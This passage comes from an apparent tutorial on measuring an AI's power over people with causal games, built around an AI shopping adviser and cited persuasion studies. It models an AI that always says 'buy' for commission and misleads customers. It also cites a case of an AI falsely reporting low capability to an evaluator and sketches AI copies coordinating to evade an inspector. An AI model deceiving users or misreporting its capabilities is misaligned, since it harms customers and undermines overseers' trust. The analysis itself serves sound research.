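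Conversely, they prove that if the parts of a system all have fixed mechanisms, then under certain conditions the modeller cannot merge them into a node that counts as an agent in any interesting sense. Under those conditions, a modeller who has drawn a person as several chance nodes with fixed probabilities won't get a decision-maker by combining them.

### How much depends on the choice of variables

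The procedure starts from a list of variables, and a different list can give a different answer. Kenton and colleagues give an example with three variables: a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if the modeller leaves out correctness.

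In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this applies to agency in general. They say an observer must choose the system's boundary, which variables to consider, which goals count as meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has a goal if "set the temperature to 20°" counts as one. Jørgensen and colleagues address a version of this problem. They note that anything is trivially an agent if its utility is constant, since every policy is then optimal, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

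Kenton has commented that he expects using coarser variables not to change whether a system contains any agency, though it could change how many agents it contains and which variables are decisions and utilities. He had no proof. Either way, a claim about an AI's power over someone should come with a list of the variables used to model it.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. Experiments can separate some of these goals by changing one and keeping the others the same, but a finer distinction is always possible. They also argue that mutual influence makes the calculations intractable, because the computation needed to find equilibria grows exponentially with the number of decisions.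 This hardly affects the adviser example, which has one message and one purchase, but it is an obstacle to modelling someone's long conversations with a chatbot.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises another criticism, that Kenton and colleagues, among others, model agents from the outside and leave out the mechanism that starts an act. To calculate power, a modeller mainly needs to predict what the person would have done otherwise, which does not require a theory of how acts begin. Knowledge of the inner mechanism would help if those predictions kept failing in new circumstances.

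### A test for the adviser example

Testing whether the person in the adviser example acts as an agent requires one more node, which represents whether an order goes through. The person presses a button marked "buy" or "cancel", which determines whether the order goes through. The payoff depends on the order and the product's quality. The path button → order → payoff has the same structure as choice → position → cheese in the mouse example.

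The experimenter announces each change in the table below and then observes what the person does when the AI says "buy". Unless the table lists a different value, the product is good with probability 0.3 and a bad purchase loses 1.

| Announced change | AI's policy | Person who decides by the payoffs | Person who obeys "buy" by reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI stops being honest and always says "buy" | Changes | Stops buying | Presses "buy" throughout |
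| The chance of a good product rises from 0.3 to 0.7 | Always "buy" | Starts buying | Presses "buy" throughout |
| A refund cuts the loss on a bad product from 1 to 0.2 | Always "buy" | Starts buying | Presses "buy" throughout |
| The buttons swap, so that "buy" cancels the order and "cancel" places it | Honest | Switches to "cancel" | Presses "buy" throughout |
| The same refund, but a coin toss decides whether the order goes through | Always "buy" | No response to the refund | Presses "buy" throughout |
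| The buttons swap, but the payoff is the same with or without an order | Honest | No response to the swap | Presses "buy" throughout |

The first four rows test for arrows into the person's decision rule, and the last two are cutting tests, which remove a causal link and check whether the person still responds. If the refund changes the person's choice only when that choice affects the order, the arrow from the payoffs is terminal, which makes the button press a decision and the payoff a utility. A person who still responded to the refund when a coin toss decided the order would be reacting to the announcement itself. If the person stops responding to the button swap once the order no longer affects the payoff, they wanted the order only for the payoff.

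The experimenter has to vary the AI's policy because a single policy can hide how the person responds to other changes. With an honest AI, "buy" guarantees a good product whether 30% or 70% of products are good, so the person has no reason to respond to the change. The experimenter would also have to test the AI that always says "buy" to find the arrow from product quality to the decision rule.

The changes must also be large enough to affect a rational person's choice. When the AI always says "buy" and a bad product loses L, buying has an expected value of 0.3 − 0.7L, which is zero when L is about 0.43. A loss of that size would leave the person almost indifferent. A refund that cut the loss to 0.5 would leave buying slightly worse than not buying, so a perfectly rational person would not respond. The cutting tests create indifference on purpose, so participants may press either button at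 random. The experimenter should therefore compare the purchase rate over many trials with and without each change.

Participants need to understand what has changed. In the dots experiment, the researchers told participants that the artificial agents differed in behaviour and that each one's performance was stable. An adviser experiment could do the same, then ask participants to state the AI's policy and what each button does before they choose. Participants who answer correctly and still press "buy" give much better evidence of a reflex than those who press it because they missed the announcement.

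The result applies only to the decision tested. The same person may weigh an AI's advice carefully when buying a car but accept a website's suggested settings without reading them, so a model that includes both choices needs a test for each. If the person adapts only partly, that is still evidence for using a decision node, although they may not follow the perfectly rational rule in the table.

The result also depends on how long the experimenter waits. Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat as an agent, but they do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known that the heater worked differently. They say the same of most trained reinforcement learning systems and their training. An AI adviser with a frozen policy would keep saying "buy" after its company stopped earning commission,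 but the company might retrain it within a month. A shopper's habit could likewise last through an afternoon in the laboratory but disappear after several bad purchases. The modeller should therefore run the test over the period in which the AI's power matters.

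## Building the game: decisions, information and goals

Once the tests show that a person acts as an agent, the modeller can draw the person and the AI as two decision-makers in a game. Vonk and colleagues advise modellers, before choosing a type of game, to identify who is involved, what each of them could do, and how their choices affect one another. The adviser example has only two agents with two options each, so the modeller can go straight to the diagram.

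1. List the agents. Here they are the person and the AI, which earns a commission of 1 on each sale. The company is not an agent in this model, because it has already decided how to reward the AI.
2. Give each agent its decision and utility nodes. The AI chooses a message and its utility is the commission. The person chooses whether to buy and gets +1, −1 or 0.
3. Draw an arrow into each decision from everything the agent sees before choosing. The AI sees the product's quality and the person sees the message. There is no arrow from quality to purchase, because the person cannot see the quality.
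4. Add the chance nodes, the remaining arrows and the probabilities. Quality is a chance node, and it is good with probability 0.3. The person's payoff depends on quality and purchase, and the commission depends on purchase alone.
5. State a rationality relation for each decision, which says what rules the agent might adopt in a given situation. Here, each agent adopts a rule that maximises its own expected utility, given the other's rule.

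### What the agents know

In these diagrams, the order of events matters only if it affects what somebody knows. In the deterrence game from the first section, the adversary cannot see whether the threat is sincere, so the game is the same as if both sides chose at once. If the modeller adds an arrow that lets the adversary see whether the threat is sincere, the adversary will attack only if it is a bluff. The threatening side then gets 1 for sincerity and −1 for bluffing, so it makes a sincere threat and the adversary does not attack.

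Hammond and colleagues assume that every agent knows the probabilities and payoffs in the model. This is a strong assumption about a shopper, who may not know how the company rewards its AI. The modeller can relax this assumption by adding a chance node for the AI's type, with an arrow to the AI's decision but not to the shopper's. Game theorists call the result a Bayesian game.

Suppose the AI is honest with probability h and otherwise always says "buy". Following its advice is worth

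0.3h − 0.4(1 − h) = 0.7h − 0.4

which is positive when h is above 4/7, or about 0.57. A person who is 60% sure that the AI is honest will therefore buy whenever it says "buy". If the AI is in fact working for commission, it makes a sale every time, although the person is rational and knows the odds.

### Rationality relations

Formally, a rationality relation pairs each situation with at least one decision rule. A situation here means the probabilities, the payoffs and the other decision rules. The relation in step 5 is called best response:

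π_D is allowed if and only if it maximises E[U], given everything else in the situation

where π_D is the rule for decision D and U is the total utility of the agent who makes it. A set of rules that satisfies all the relations is a rational outcome. When each agent makes only one decision, the rational outcomes under best response are the Nash equilibria. When an agent makes several, checking them one at a time is too lenient. Someone who would enjoy a trip only if they both bought a ticket and took the day off cannot gain by changing just one of these choices.

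The best-response condition also doesn't restrict what agents would do in situations that never arise. Hammond and colleagues give an example with two warehouse robots. The first moves quickly or slowly, and may break things if it moves quickly. The second sees which speed the first chose and can then patrol. Patrolling lets it repair any damage, but lowers its payoff by 1 and may obstruct the first robot. If the second robot would patrol in either case, the first does best by moving quickly, and these strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But after a slow move there is nothing to repair, so the second robot would get 5 for patrolling and 6 for staying put. A stricter relation, subgame perfection, rules out patrolling after a slow move because it requires best responses in every part of the game that the modeller can solve separately.

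These choices matter for measuring power, because what a person "would otherwise do" is often a response to something the AI never does. Looser relations are also possible, such as one that allows any rule with close to the maximum expected utility.

### Three versions of the model

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) consists of a set of agents, an acyclic graph and a set of parameters. The graph's variables are chance, decision and utility variables, and each decision and utility belongs to one agent. The parameters give a table P(v | pa_V) for every chance and utility variable V, where pa_V stands for the values of the variables with arrows into V. Decision variables have no tables until the agents supply decision rules π_D(d | pa_D). The tables and rules then multiply together, as in the burglar graph. In the adviser example:

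P(quality, message, purchase) = P(quality) × π_AI(message | quality) × π_person(purchase | message)

A causal game is a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) that becomes a causal Bayesian network whatever decision rules the agents adopt, so its arrows always represent the effects of interventions correctly.

A structural causal game also gives each variable V a background variable E_V, which is independent of the other background variables. Each chance or utility variable is an exact function of its direct causes and its background variable. Any choice of deterministic decision rules turns the game into a structural causal model. If one hidden factor affects two variables, the modeller should draw it as a chance node, because the background variables must be independent.

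| Model | A question it can answer about the adviser |
|---|---|
| MAID | The person bought the product. How likely is it to be good? |
| Causal game | If an engineer forced the AI to say "buy", how likely would a sale be? |
| Structural causal game | The AI said "buy" and the person bought. Would they have bought if it had said "don't"? |

A modeller can also use each model to answer the questions in the rows above it. If there are several equilibria, a question may have several answers. A modeller who only wants Dahl's p1 − p2 can use a causal game, which requires less knowledge of exact functions.

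That extra knowledge is hardest to get when a person randomises. Suppose someone decides by tossing a coin, so they buy with probability 0.5 after either message. The AI says "buy" and they buy. If a single toss determines what they do after either message, they would certainly have bought after "don't" as well. If they make a separate toss for each message, the probability that they would have bought after "don't" is 0.5. As with the two Senates in the first section, the probability of buying after each message is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Hammond and colleagues assume separate tosses when the modeller has no information about which case applies.

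### Which decision rule depends on which

Koller and Milch call one decision rule strategically relevant to another if changing the first can stop the second from being optimal. Checking this by calculation would mean trying every possible set of probabilities and payoffs, but there is an equivalent test that uses only the graph. To find out whether the AI's rule is relevant to the person's:

1. Add a node for the AI's rule, with an arrow to the AI's message.
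2. Mark as known the person's decision and everything the person sees before making it.
3. Look for an open path from the new node to any of the person's utilities that their decision can affect.

Knowing a variable in the middle of a path closes the path, unless two arrows on the path point into that variable. A path with such a variable is open only if we know the variable or one of its effects. For example, suppose a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. The two events are unrelated, but once we know that the alarm has sounded, learning of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

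In the adviser example, the path to check is

AI's rule → message ← quality → person's payoff

The arrows meet at the message, which the person knows, so the path is open and the AI's rule is relevant. The word "buy" is evidence about quality only for someone who has some idea of when the AI uses it. The path in the other direction is person's rule → purchase → commission. This path is also open, because the AI does not know the purchase when it chooses a message.

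The table below gives the results of the same test for the probabilities and payoffs. The last column is for a person who can both inspect the product and hear the message. "No" means that an agent's rule does not depend directly on the feature once the agent knows the other agent's rule.

| Feature | AI's rule | Person's rule | Person's rule if they can see the quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the product is good | No | Yes | No |
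| AI's commission | Yes | No | No |
| Person's payoffs | No | Yes | Yes |
| The other agent's rule | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone who can see the quality does not need to know the AI's rule, just as Bob does not need to know Alice's in the tree-poisoning game. The commission is irrelevant to the person for a different reason, which is that it matters only because it changes what the AI says. Real shoppers rarely know an AI's rule, so they may care about the commission as a clue to it.

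This test assumes that agents choose well even in situations that never arise. Hammond and colleagues give another version that assumes only best responses. It adds one dependence to the original game, making the AI's rule depend on the chance that a product is good. If every product were good, the AI's expected utility would not depend on what it would say about a bad one, so any answer would count as a best response.

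### Rules that depend on each other

The two rules in the adviser example form a cycle. If the person follows an honest AI's advice, the AI gains by switching to advising "buy" every time, and the person then gains by never buying. Always advising "buy" and never buying are together an equilibrium.

No equilibrium of this game produces any sales. If one message led to more sales than the other, the AI would always send it, so it would carry no information and the person would not buy. Both messages must therefore lead to equal sales. After at least one message that the AI sends, the person believes the chance of a good product is 0.3 or lower and does not buy. The other message must then lead to no sales either.

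The loop is between the decision rules, and it appears only when the modeller adds mechanism variables for them. The events themselves still happen in order, with the AI speaking before the person chooses. Ordinary causal models exclude loops between mechanisms by assuming that the mechanisms are independent, so changing how one variable responds to its causes does not change how the others respond to theirs. The person in the adviser example violates this assumption. To turn a causal model into a game, the modeller therefore has to relabel some chance nodes as decisions and also look for decision rules that satisfy all the rationality relations together. As with simultaneous equations, there may be one solution, several or none.

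### Memory and the existence of an equilibrium

Whether a solution exists depends partly on what agents remember. An agent has perfect recall if, at each decision, it knows all its earlier decisions and everything it knew when it made them. Sufficient recall is weaker and requires only that the strategic relevance arrows among the agent's own decision rules do not form a cycle. A person who takes advice on two unrelated products can forget the first message before hearing about the second and still have sufficient recall, because the first purchase does not affect the second.

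If every agent has sufficient recall, the game has at least one Nash equilibrium in which agents randomise separately at each decision, and at least one subgame perfect equilibrium. The adviser game meets this condition because each agent makes only one decision. The cycle between the AI's decision rule and the person's does not violate it, because the condition applies only to cycles among a single agent's decision rules.

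A game can have no equilibrium when one player is an AI that runs as several copies. Suppose two copies of one AI each choose folder A or folder B without seeing the other's choice. The AI scores 1 if both copies choose the same folder and a human inspector opens the other one. Otherwise the inspector scores 1. If the copies randomise separately, this game has no equilibrium, because one side can always do better by changing its strategy. When the inspector opens each folder half the time, the AI does best only if its copies are certain to agree, so both must always choose A or both always choose B. The inspector should then always open the folder they choose, and the copies should switch to the other one. If the inspector opens one folder more often, the copies should always choose the other, and the inspector should then switch to that folder.

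The copies can restore an equilibrium by sharing one coin toss in advance, and the AI then scores half the time. This is a mixed policy, meaning that the agent randomises once, over complete plans. Nash proved that a finite game always has an equilibrium in mixed policies, but Hammond and colleagues point out that a subgame perfect one may still not exist if an agent lacks sufficient recall. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, uses mixed policies and two kinds of correlated equilibrium to solve games with forgetful or absent-minded agents. A modeller who allows such policies should be able to say how the copies would coordinate, for instance through a shared random seed.

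### Game trees and other formalisms

Game theorists more often draw a sequence of choices as a tree, in which each branch is one possible history. The adviser game's tree has eight endings, one for each combination of quality, message and purchase. A tree for ten independent rounds would have 8^10 endings, about a billion, whereas a MAID needs only five nodes for each round. Hammond and colleagues show how to convert between trees and MAIDs, and prove that the conversion preserves Nash equilibria.

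A tree also loses some causal information. The person's decision appears at four places in the adviser tree, but the tree does not show that all four are the same variable. The modeller needs to know that they are to work out what would happen if somebody forced the person to buy. A diagram can also reveal more parts of a game that the modeller can solve separately. In one of Hammond and colleagues' examples, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a hiring system observes the worker's education but not whether the worker is lazy. If the firm cares only about education, the diagram shows that the modeller can solve the system's decision on its own. The tree has no separate part for that decision, because the system cannot tell lazy workers' branches from the others.

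Trees are better for situations that unfold very differently depending on early choices. If a person closes a chat after the first message, the later messages are never sent, but a diagram still has nodes for them. Game theorists have also developed more refinements of equilibrium for trees than for diagrams.

For questions about responsibility, a modeller might prefer causal concurrent game structures, which *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) builds from structural causal models. These are graphs of the states a system can pass through, in which each action by an agent is an intervention on one of the causal model's variables. In the paper's main example, an obstacle is in front of a car whose driver is distracted. A detector signals to the driving assistant, which brakes, and there is no collision. Without the signal, the assistant would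 not have braked and the car would have crashed.

Kerkhove and colleagues connect this kind of cause with strategy. In their account, the actions of a group with no superfluous members are a but-for cause of an outcome if and only if the group could have prevented it while everyone else behaved as the causal model prescribes. The driver and the detector could together have produced a crash, but they are not a joint cause of the safe outcome, because the detector could have produced the crash alone.

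This approach can show which groups were able to change a particular outcome without assuming anything about what they wanted. But it has no utilities or probabilities, and each structure covers only one set of background conditions. It is also less suited to measuring an AI's power, because it assumes that "everyone else behaves as the model prescribes", which fixes the person's responses. In the adviser example, it could correctly attribute one sale to the honest AI's message, but would not show that the person stops listening when the AI's policy changes.

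*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* has the opposite strengths. Its models can link one period to the next and limit the available actions, so that a shopper, for example, cannot spend more than they have. They can also treat memory as a choice. In one example, an agent with an uncertain income decides how accurately to remember past observations, with a larger penalty for greater accuracy. This would be useful for modelling a person who relies on an AI partly to avoid remembering things. However, the framework currently covers only one agent, so the AI would have to be modelled as part of the environment.

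### Common errors

Several mistakes in drawing the game produce recognisable symptoms. The examples below use the adviser game.

| Error | Example | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information arrow | No arrow from message to purchase | The model predicts no sales under any AI, so the AI never has any power |
| Extra information arrow | An arrow from quality to purchase, though the person cannot see the quality | The model predicts a sale with probability 0.3 under every AI, so nobody can mislead the person |
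| A utility the person does not hold | The model gives −1 for a bad product, but the person minds only 0.2 | The person buys from an AI that always says "buy", and the modeller mistakes this for persuasion |
| Two people merged into one node | One partner places the orders and minds a bad product only 0.1, while the other pays for it | The household keeps buying at a loss, and a refund to the partner who pays changes nothing |
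| Missing memory arrow | A person's second decision has no arrow from a related first one | The person contradicts their own earlier choice, or the modeller finds no equilibrium |

The modeller can catch the first two errors by solving the game for two AIs whose results are known. The probability of a sale should be 0.3 with the honest AI and 0 with the one that always says "buy". Wrong utilities and merged people are harder to detect, because both examples in the table fit the honest adviser's records perfectly. To find them, the modeller has to change one person's payoff at a time, as in the refund test, and see whether the purchases change.

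## Stating the counterfactual: what changes and who knows

When the company replaced the honest adviser with an AI that always says "buy", the sale probability was 1 with the person modelled as a fitted chance node and 0 with the person modelled as a decision node. But the decision-node model gives 0 only if the person knows about the switch. If the company switches the AI secretly, it also gives 1. The question "what would the person otherwise have done?" therefore has no definite answer until the modeller states what would have been different and who would have known.

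### Changes before and after people choose their rules

Agents can adapt to a pre-policy intervention because they know about it before they choose their decision rules. A post-policy intervention leaves their rules unchanged, even if those rules no longer make sense. To calculate the effect of an intervention, the modeller alters the game before solving it if the intervention is pre-policy, and after solving it if the intervention is post-policy.

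In the mechanised graph, the modeller represents an open switch by changing the message's mechanism variable, which is the AI's decision rule. An arrow runs from this variable to the person's decision rule, so the person's rule also changes and they stop buying. The modeller represents a secret switch by setting the message itself to "buy" and leaving the person's rule as it was under the honest AI.

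The gap can be large in other games too. In the previous section's job-market example from Hammond and colleagues, the hiring system's only input is a worker's education. Half of the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A job adds 5 to a worker's payoff, and university subtracts 1 for a hard-working person and 2 for a lazy one. In one equilibrium nobody goes to university, and the system hires everyone but would reject a graduate. Suppose somebody forces every worker to attend university. If the firm does not know, its system rejects them all, and their average payoff is −1.5. If the firm knows before it chooses a hiring rule, a degree is no longer evidence of whether a worker is hard-working, so the system hires them all and their average payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

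Hammond and colleagues stress that the distinction depends on what the decision-maker knows, not on when the change happens. A company could switch its AI a month before a customer first visits, and the change would still be post-policy if the customer believed the AI was honest. If the company announces the switch in advance and the customer takes it into account, the change is pre-policy.

Some frameworks allow only one of the two. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) recomputes the equilibrium after every intervention, which in effect assumes that everybody adapts to every change.

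### Changes that only some agents know about

Often one agent knows about a change and another does not. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, let each agent know about a different subset of the changes. They prove that a modeller can build any intervention from four operations, shown here with the adviser:

- **Fix an ordinary variable, or give it a new table.** An engineer forces the AI to say "buy".
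- **Fix a mechanism variable.** The company gives the AI a new decision rule, or a better factory raises the chance that a product is good.
- **Add a variable.** A regulator requires a warning label, which the person sees before choosing.
- **Remove a variable.** The company withdraws the adviser, so there is no message.

Removing the message produces the "no AI" case in Dahl's comparison. It also removes the arrow from the AI's decision rule to the person's, because the AI's rule mattered to the person only through the message. Mishra and colleagues call this a side effect of the intervention and give a graphical test for it.

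Their algorithm calculates the result when agents know different things:

1. Sort the changes into an ordered list of batches, so that each agent's picture of the game matches its state after one of the batches.
2. Apply the next batch and solve the game.
3. Fix the decision rules of the agents whose picture matches this state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no batches are left, then calculate the probability of the outcome.

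The printed pseudocode fixes the agents' rules before it applies each batch, but the theorem behind it requires the order given here. If a game has several equilibria, the algorithm picks one at random.

For the secret switch, the modeller first sets the AI's rule to "honest", solves for the person's best response and fixes it. The modeller then changes the AI's rule to "always say buy", and the result is a certain sale. For the open switch, the modeller makes both changes before solving for the person's rule, and there is no sale. (Setting an agent's rule in public is also how these models represent commitment.)

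A batch of changes can also undo an earlier batch. Mishra and colleagues describe a worker with another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, and a firm with new hiring quotas that the worker doesn't know about. The modeller can first add the offer and fix the worker's rule, then remove the offer, add the quotas and fix the firm's rule, and finally restore the offer.

The same method can represent deception. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, each choose whether to cooperate with the other or defect. They get one year each if both cooperate and two years each if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other gets five years. Both normally defect, for a total of four years. Now somebody tells Alice, but not Bob, that they will both go free if both cooperate. Alice sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If she picks between them by a coin toss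 while Bob defects, the expected total rises to 4.5 years. This total is the same whether or not the offer is real, because Bob never cooperates.

Alice reasons here as if Bob had heard the same news, because the algorithm gives each agent one model of the game and the agent assumes the others share it. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) removes this restriction by letting agents assign probabilities to several possible games and to what the other agents believe. The agents need not start from the same probabilities.

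In their example, a human tests whether an AI reports its capabilities honestly, and the human can see the true level. The AI wrongly believes that the human cannot see it and that the human wants to deploy only weak systems. A highly capable AI therefore reports low capability, and the human sees that the report is false and does not deploy the AI. This outcome is not an equilibrium of the real game or of the game the AI believes it is playing.

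### A suspicious person

The previous section showed that a person who is unsure which adviser they face will follow the advice if they think there is at least a 4/7 probability that the adviser is honest. Let s be their suspicion, the probability they give to the adviser being sales-driven. When the adviser says "buy", they buy only if s is at most 3/7, or about 0.43.

| Person's suspicion | Sale probability if the AI is honest | Sale probability if the AI always says "buy" |
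|---|---|---|
| Below 3/7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Above 3/7 | 0 | 0 |

A warning that raises s from 0 to 0.4 has no effect on this person, but one that raises it from 0.4 to 0.45 stops every purchase. Suspicion above the threshold also makes the honest AI useless to the person, who loses the 0.3 that its advice was worth.

The threshold applies to suspicion before the AI speaks. Hearing "buy" raises the suspicion that the adviser is sales-driven, because an honest one says it only 30% of the time. Someone who starts with s = 3/7 is about 71% sure that the adviser is sales-driven after hearing "buy", yet is indifferent between buying and not buying. A survey measuring suspicion after the conversation would therefore have to use the higher threshold of about 71%.

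People differ in how suspicious they are, so a group responds more gradually. If suspicion is spread evenly between 0 and 1, 3/7 of people buy from the AI that always says "buy", so the group's sale probability is 0.43.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, changed what people knew and kept the AI the same. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted attitudes towards the policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when participants saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as an AI. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim of persuading them, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

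The AI label gave participants little new information, since 98–99% of those in every group recognised that they were talking to an AI. This fits the model, in which information matters only if it changes what the person believes about the AI's policy. But the person in the model would ignore an adviser known to say "buy" every time, and these participants still moved half as much. One likely reason is that the chatbot used facts and evidence, which can be informative even from a biased source, whereas the adviser only says "buy".

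### One observed purchase

The probabilities so far describe a type of person in a type of situation. Hammond and colleagues address one person on one occasion by adapting Pearl's three steps for computing counterfactuals to games. They let agents choose new decision rules in the second step.

Suppose the company has secretly installed the AI that always says "buy", and its customers' suspicion is spread evenly between 0 and 1. One customer hears "buy" and buys. Would they have bought if a warning had raised every customer's suspicion by 0.2?

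1. **Update on what happened.** The customer bought, so their suspicion was at most 3/7. It is now spread evenly between 0 and 3/7.
2. **Intervene and let people adapt.** The warning adds 0.2 to the customer's suspicion, and they choose a new rule. They still buy if their original suspicion was at most 3/7 − 0.2, or about 0.23.
3. **Recompute the outcome.** The probability that they would still have bought is 0.23/0.43, or about 0.53.

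The warning would therefore have stopped this purchase with probability 0.47. For a customer the modeller knows nothing about, the warning lowers the probability of a sale from 0.43 to 0.23. The observed customer is more likely than this unknown customer to buy despite the warning, because the purchase is evidence that the observed customer is trusting.

The answer for the same purchase depends on what we change. If the AI had said "don't" on that occasion, the customer would have kept the same decision rule and certainly not bought, because they believe only an honest adviser says "don't".

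If there are several equilibria after a pre-policy change, the modeller must also decide which would hold.

### When people choose at random

The calculation was possible because the customer's suspicion was the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds. If part of a choice is random, the modeller must also assume something about what happens to the randomness in the counterfactual world. The example of the coin-tossing buyer in the previous section showed that this assumption cannot be derived from observed probabilities. The same problem affects any measure of influence on an individual.

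Suppose a sales pitch by an AI raises the chance of a purchase from 0.5 to 0.8. Somebody hears the pitch and buys. The chance that they would have bought anyway depends on how the randomness works:

| Assumption | Would have bought anyway | The pitch made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw decides both cases, and a higher purchase probability never prevents a purchase | 0.625 | 0.375 |
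| Each case has its own independent draw | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The people who would buy without the pitch are, as far as possible, those it puts off | 0.375 | 0.625 |

In the first row, a number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the person buys if it is below the purchase probability, which is 0.8 with the pitch and 0.5 without it. A buyer who heard the pitch must have drawn a number below 0.8, and would have bought without the pitch if that number was also below 0.5. The probability that they would have bought without it is therefore 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. All three assumptions reproduce the same two purchase probabilities.

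Hammond and colleagues use independent draws by default, including when a person switches to a new decision rule. This suits an actual coin toss or a momentary distraction. A single draw seems better when the randomness stands for something lasting that the modeller cannot see, such as taste. Independent draws also imply that the pitch puts off 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of people, who would buy without it but not with it.

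Choices among three or more options raise a further difficulty. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example in which a change leaves the observed outcome as likely as before but makes another outcome less likely. Under one way of modelling the randomness, the outcome that became less likely would have happened instead. For a shopper, this would mean switching to a product because it had become less appealing.

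To rule this out, they give each option a random bonus from the Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. The outcome is the option with the highest sum of bonus and log-probability, and the bonuses stay the same in both worlds. With two options, this agrees with the first row of the table. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses the method to work out what a language model would have written if the model had been changed. The paper notes that other methods also avoid the odd result, but shows that this one is the only choice if each option gets an independent noisy score and the highest score determines the outcome, as in Thurstone's classic psychological model. The same issue arises in a model of power if the AI samples its messages at random.

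### A complete statement of power

The modeller can now write an AI's power as the difference between two queries:

M = P(x_{π,k} | z) − P(x_{π′,k′} | z)

Here x_{π,k} means that outcome x happens when the AI follows policy π and the person knows k. The second query replaces π and k with an alternative policy π′ and knowledge k′. In both queries, z describes the people concerned. When z includes something that a particular person did, the queries are counterfactual, and answering them requires the assumptions above about randomness.

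A complete statement of the AI's power therefore names:

- **the AI's alternative policy**, as well as its actual one
- **the person's knowledge** of the AI's policy in each case
- **the outcome**, such as any sale or the sale of a bad product
- **the population**, which may be all customers, a subgroup or one observed person

In Dahl's measure, the alternative is that A does not take the action. For an AI adviser, this could mean that it says "don't", says nothing or does not exist, so the modeller has to choose one.

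The first row of the next table gives a starting statement in which the AI always says "buy", the person believes the AI is honest, the alternative is no AI, and the outcome is a sale. Each later row changes only the parts it lists.

| Change to the starting statement | With the AI | Alternative | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The alternative is an honest AI | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The person knows the AI's policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
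| The person knows the AI's policy, and the alternative is an AI they know to be honest | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| The outcome is the sale of a bad product | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| The customers' suspicion is spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |

The negative figure means a company loses sales by openly replacing an honest adviser with a sales-driven one. A regulator might care most about the sale of bad products. The AI's power over that outcome is 0.7, whether the alternative is an honest AI or no AI.

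In real experiments too, the figure for an AI's power depends on what it is compared with. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored titles, 61.2% chose one. The figure was 22.4% with a search engine that listed sponsored titles near the top, and 26.8% with a chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally. The persuasive chatbot's power was therefore 38.8 percentage points compared with search and 34.4 compared with the neutral chatbot. The second comparison isolates the effect of persuasion better, because both groups used a chatbot.

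When Salvi and colleagues warned participants and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, which was not a significant drop. This does not necessarily conflict with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result, because the disclosures and the stakes were different. Sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, so a participant who knew about the promotion could still reasonably accept the recommendation. In the adviser example, knowing the policy matters because following the advice leads to a loss.

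The choice of outcome mattered more in this experiment. Participants could keep their book or take a $1 bonus, and the share who kept it did not differ significantly among the groups. The chatbot had considerable power over which book people chose but no clear power over whether they preferred it to a dollar. Dahl warned against combining such figures into one score. He could get ten students to attend a Friday exam, and the police could stop about half the students parked near his office from overstaying, but he saw no valid way to say whether he or the police had more power.

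The same effect can give different percentages depending on the group in which it is measured. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, distinguish two rates, which the sales pitch illustrates. If the pitch puts nobody off, it wins over 0.8 − 0.5 = 30% of all customers. That is 0.3/0.5 = 60% of those who would not have bought without it (the forward persuasion rate) and 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of those who heard it and bought (the backward rate). If the pitch may put some people off, 60% and 37.5% are only lower bounds.

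The forward rate suits questions about how persuasive an AI is, because it leaves out customers who were going to buy anyway. The backward rate suits questions about responsibility for past purchases. Jun and Lee point out that a small average effect can hide a strong influence on a few people. If 95% of customers would buy without a pitch and 98% would buy with one, the AI's power over all customers is only 0.03, but the AI persuades 60% of those who would otherwise have refused.

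## Reporting power when there are several equilibria

A question about an AI's power has one answer if the modeller draws the person as a chance node, but it may have several if the person is a decision-maker, because the same payoffs can support several equilibrium pairs of decision rules. This problem did not arise with the adviser that works for commission, because none of its equilibria produces a sale, but it does arise with an adviser that shares the person's goals.

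### A shared goal and three meanings

Suppose the adviser example stays the same, except that the AI's utility is the person's own payoff instead of a commission. The game now has three kinds of equilibrium, which we can call literal, ignored and inverted.

| Equilibrium | AI's rule | Person's rule | Effect of "buy" rather than "don't" on the chance of purchase | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
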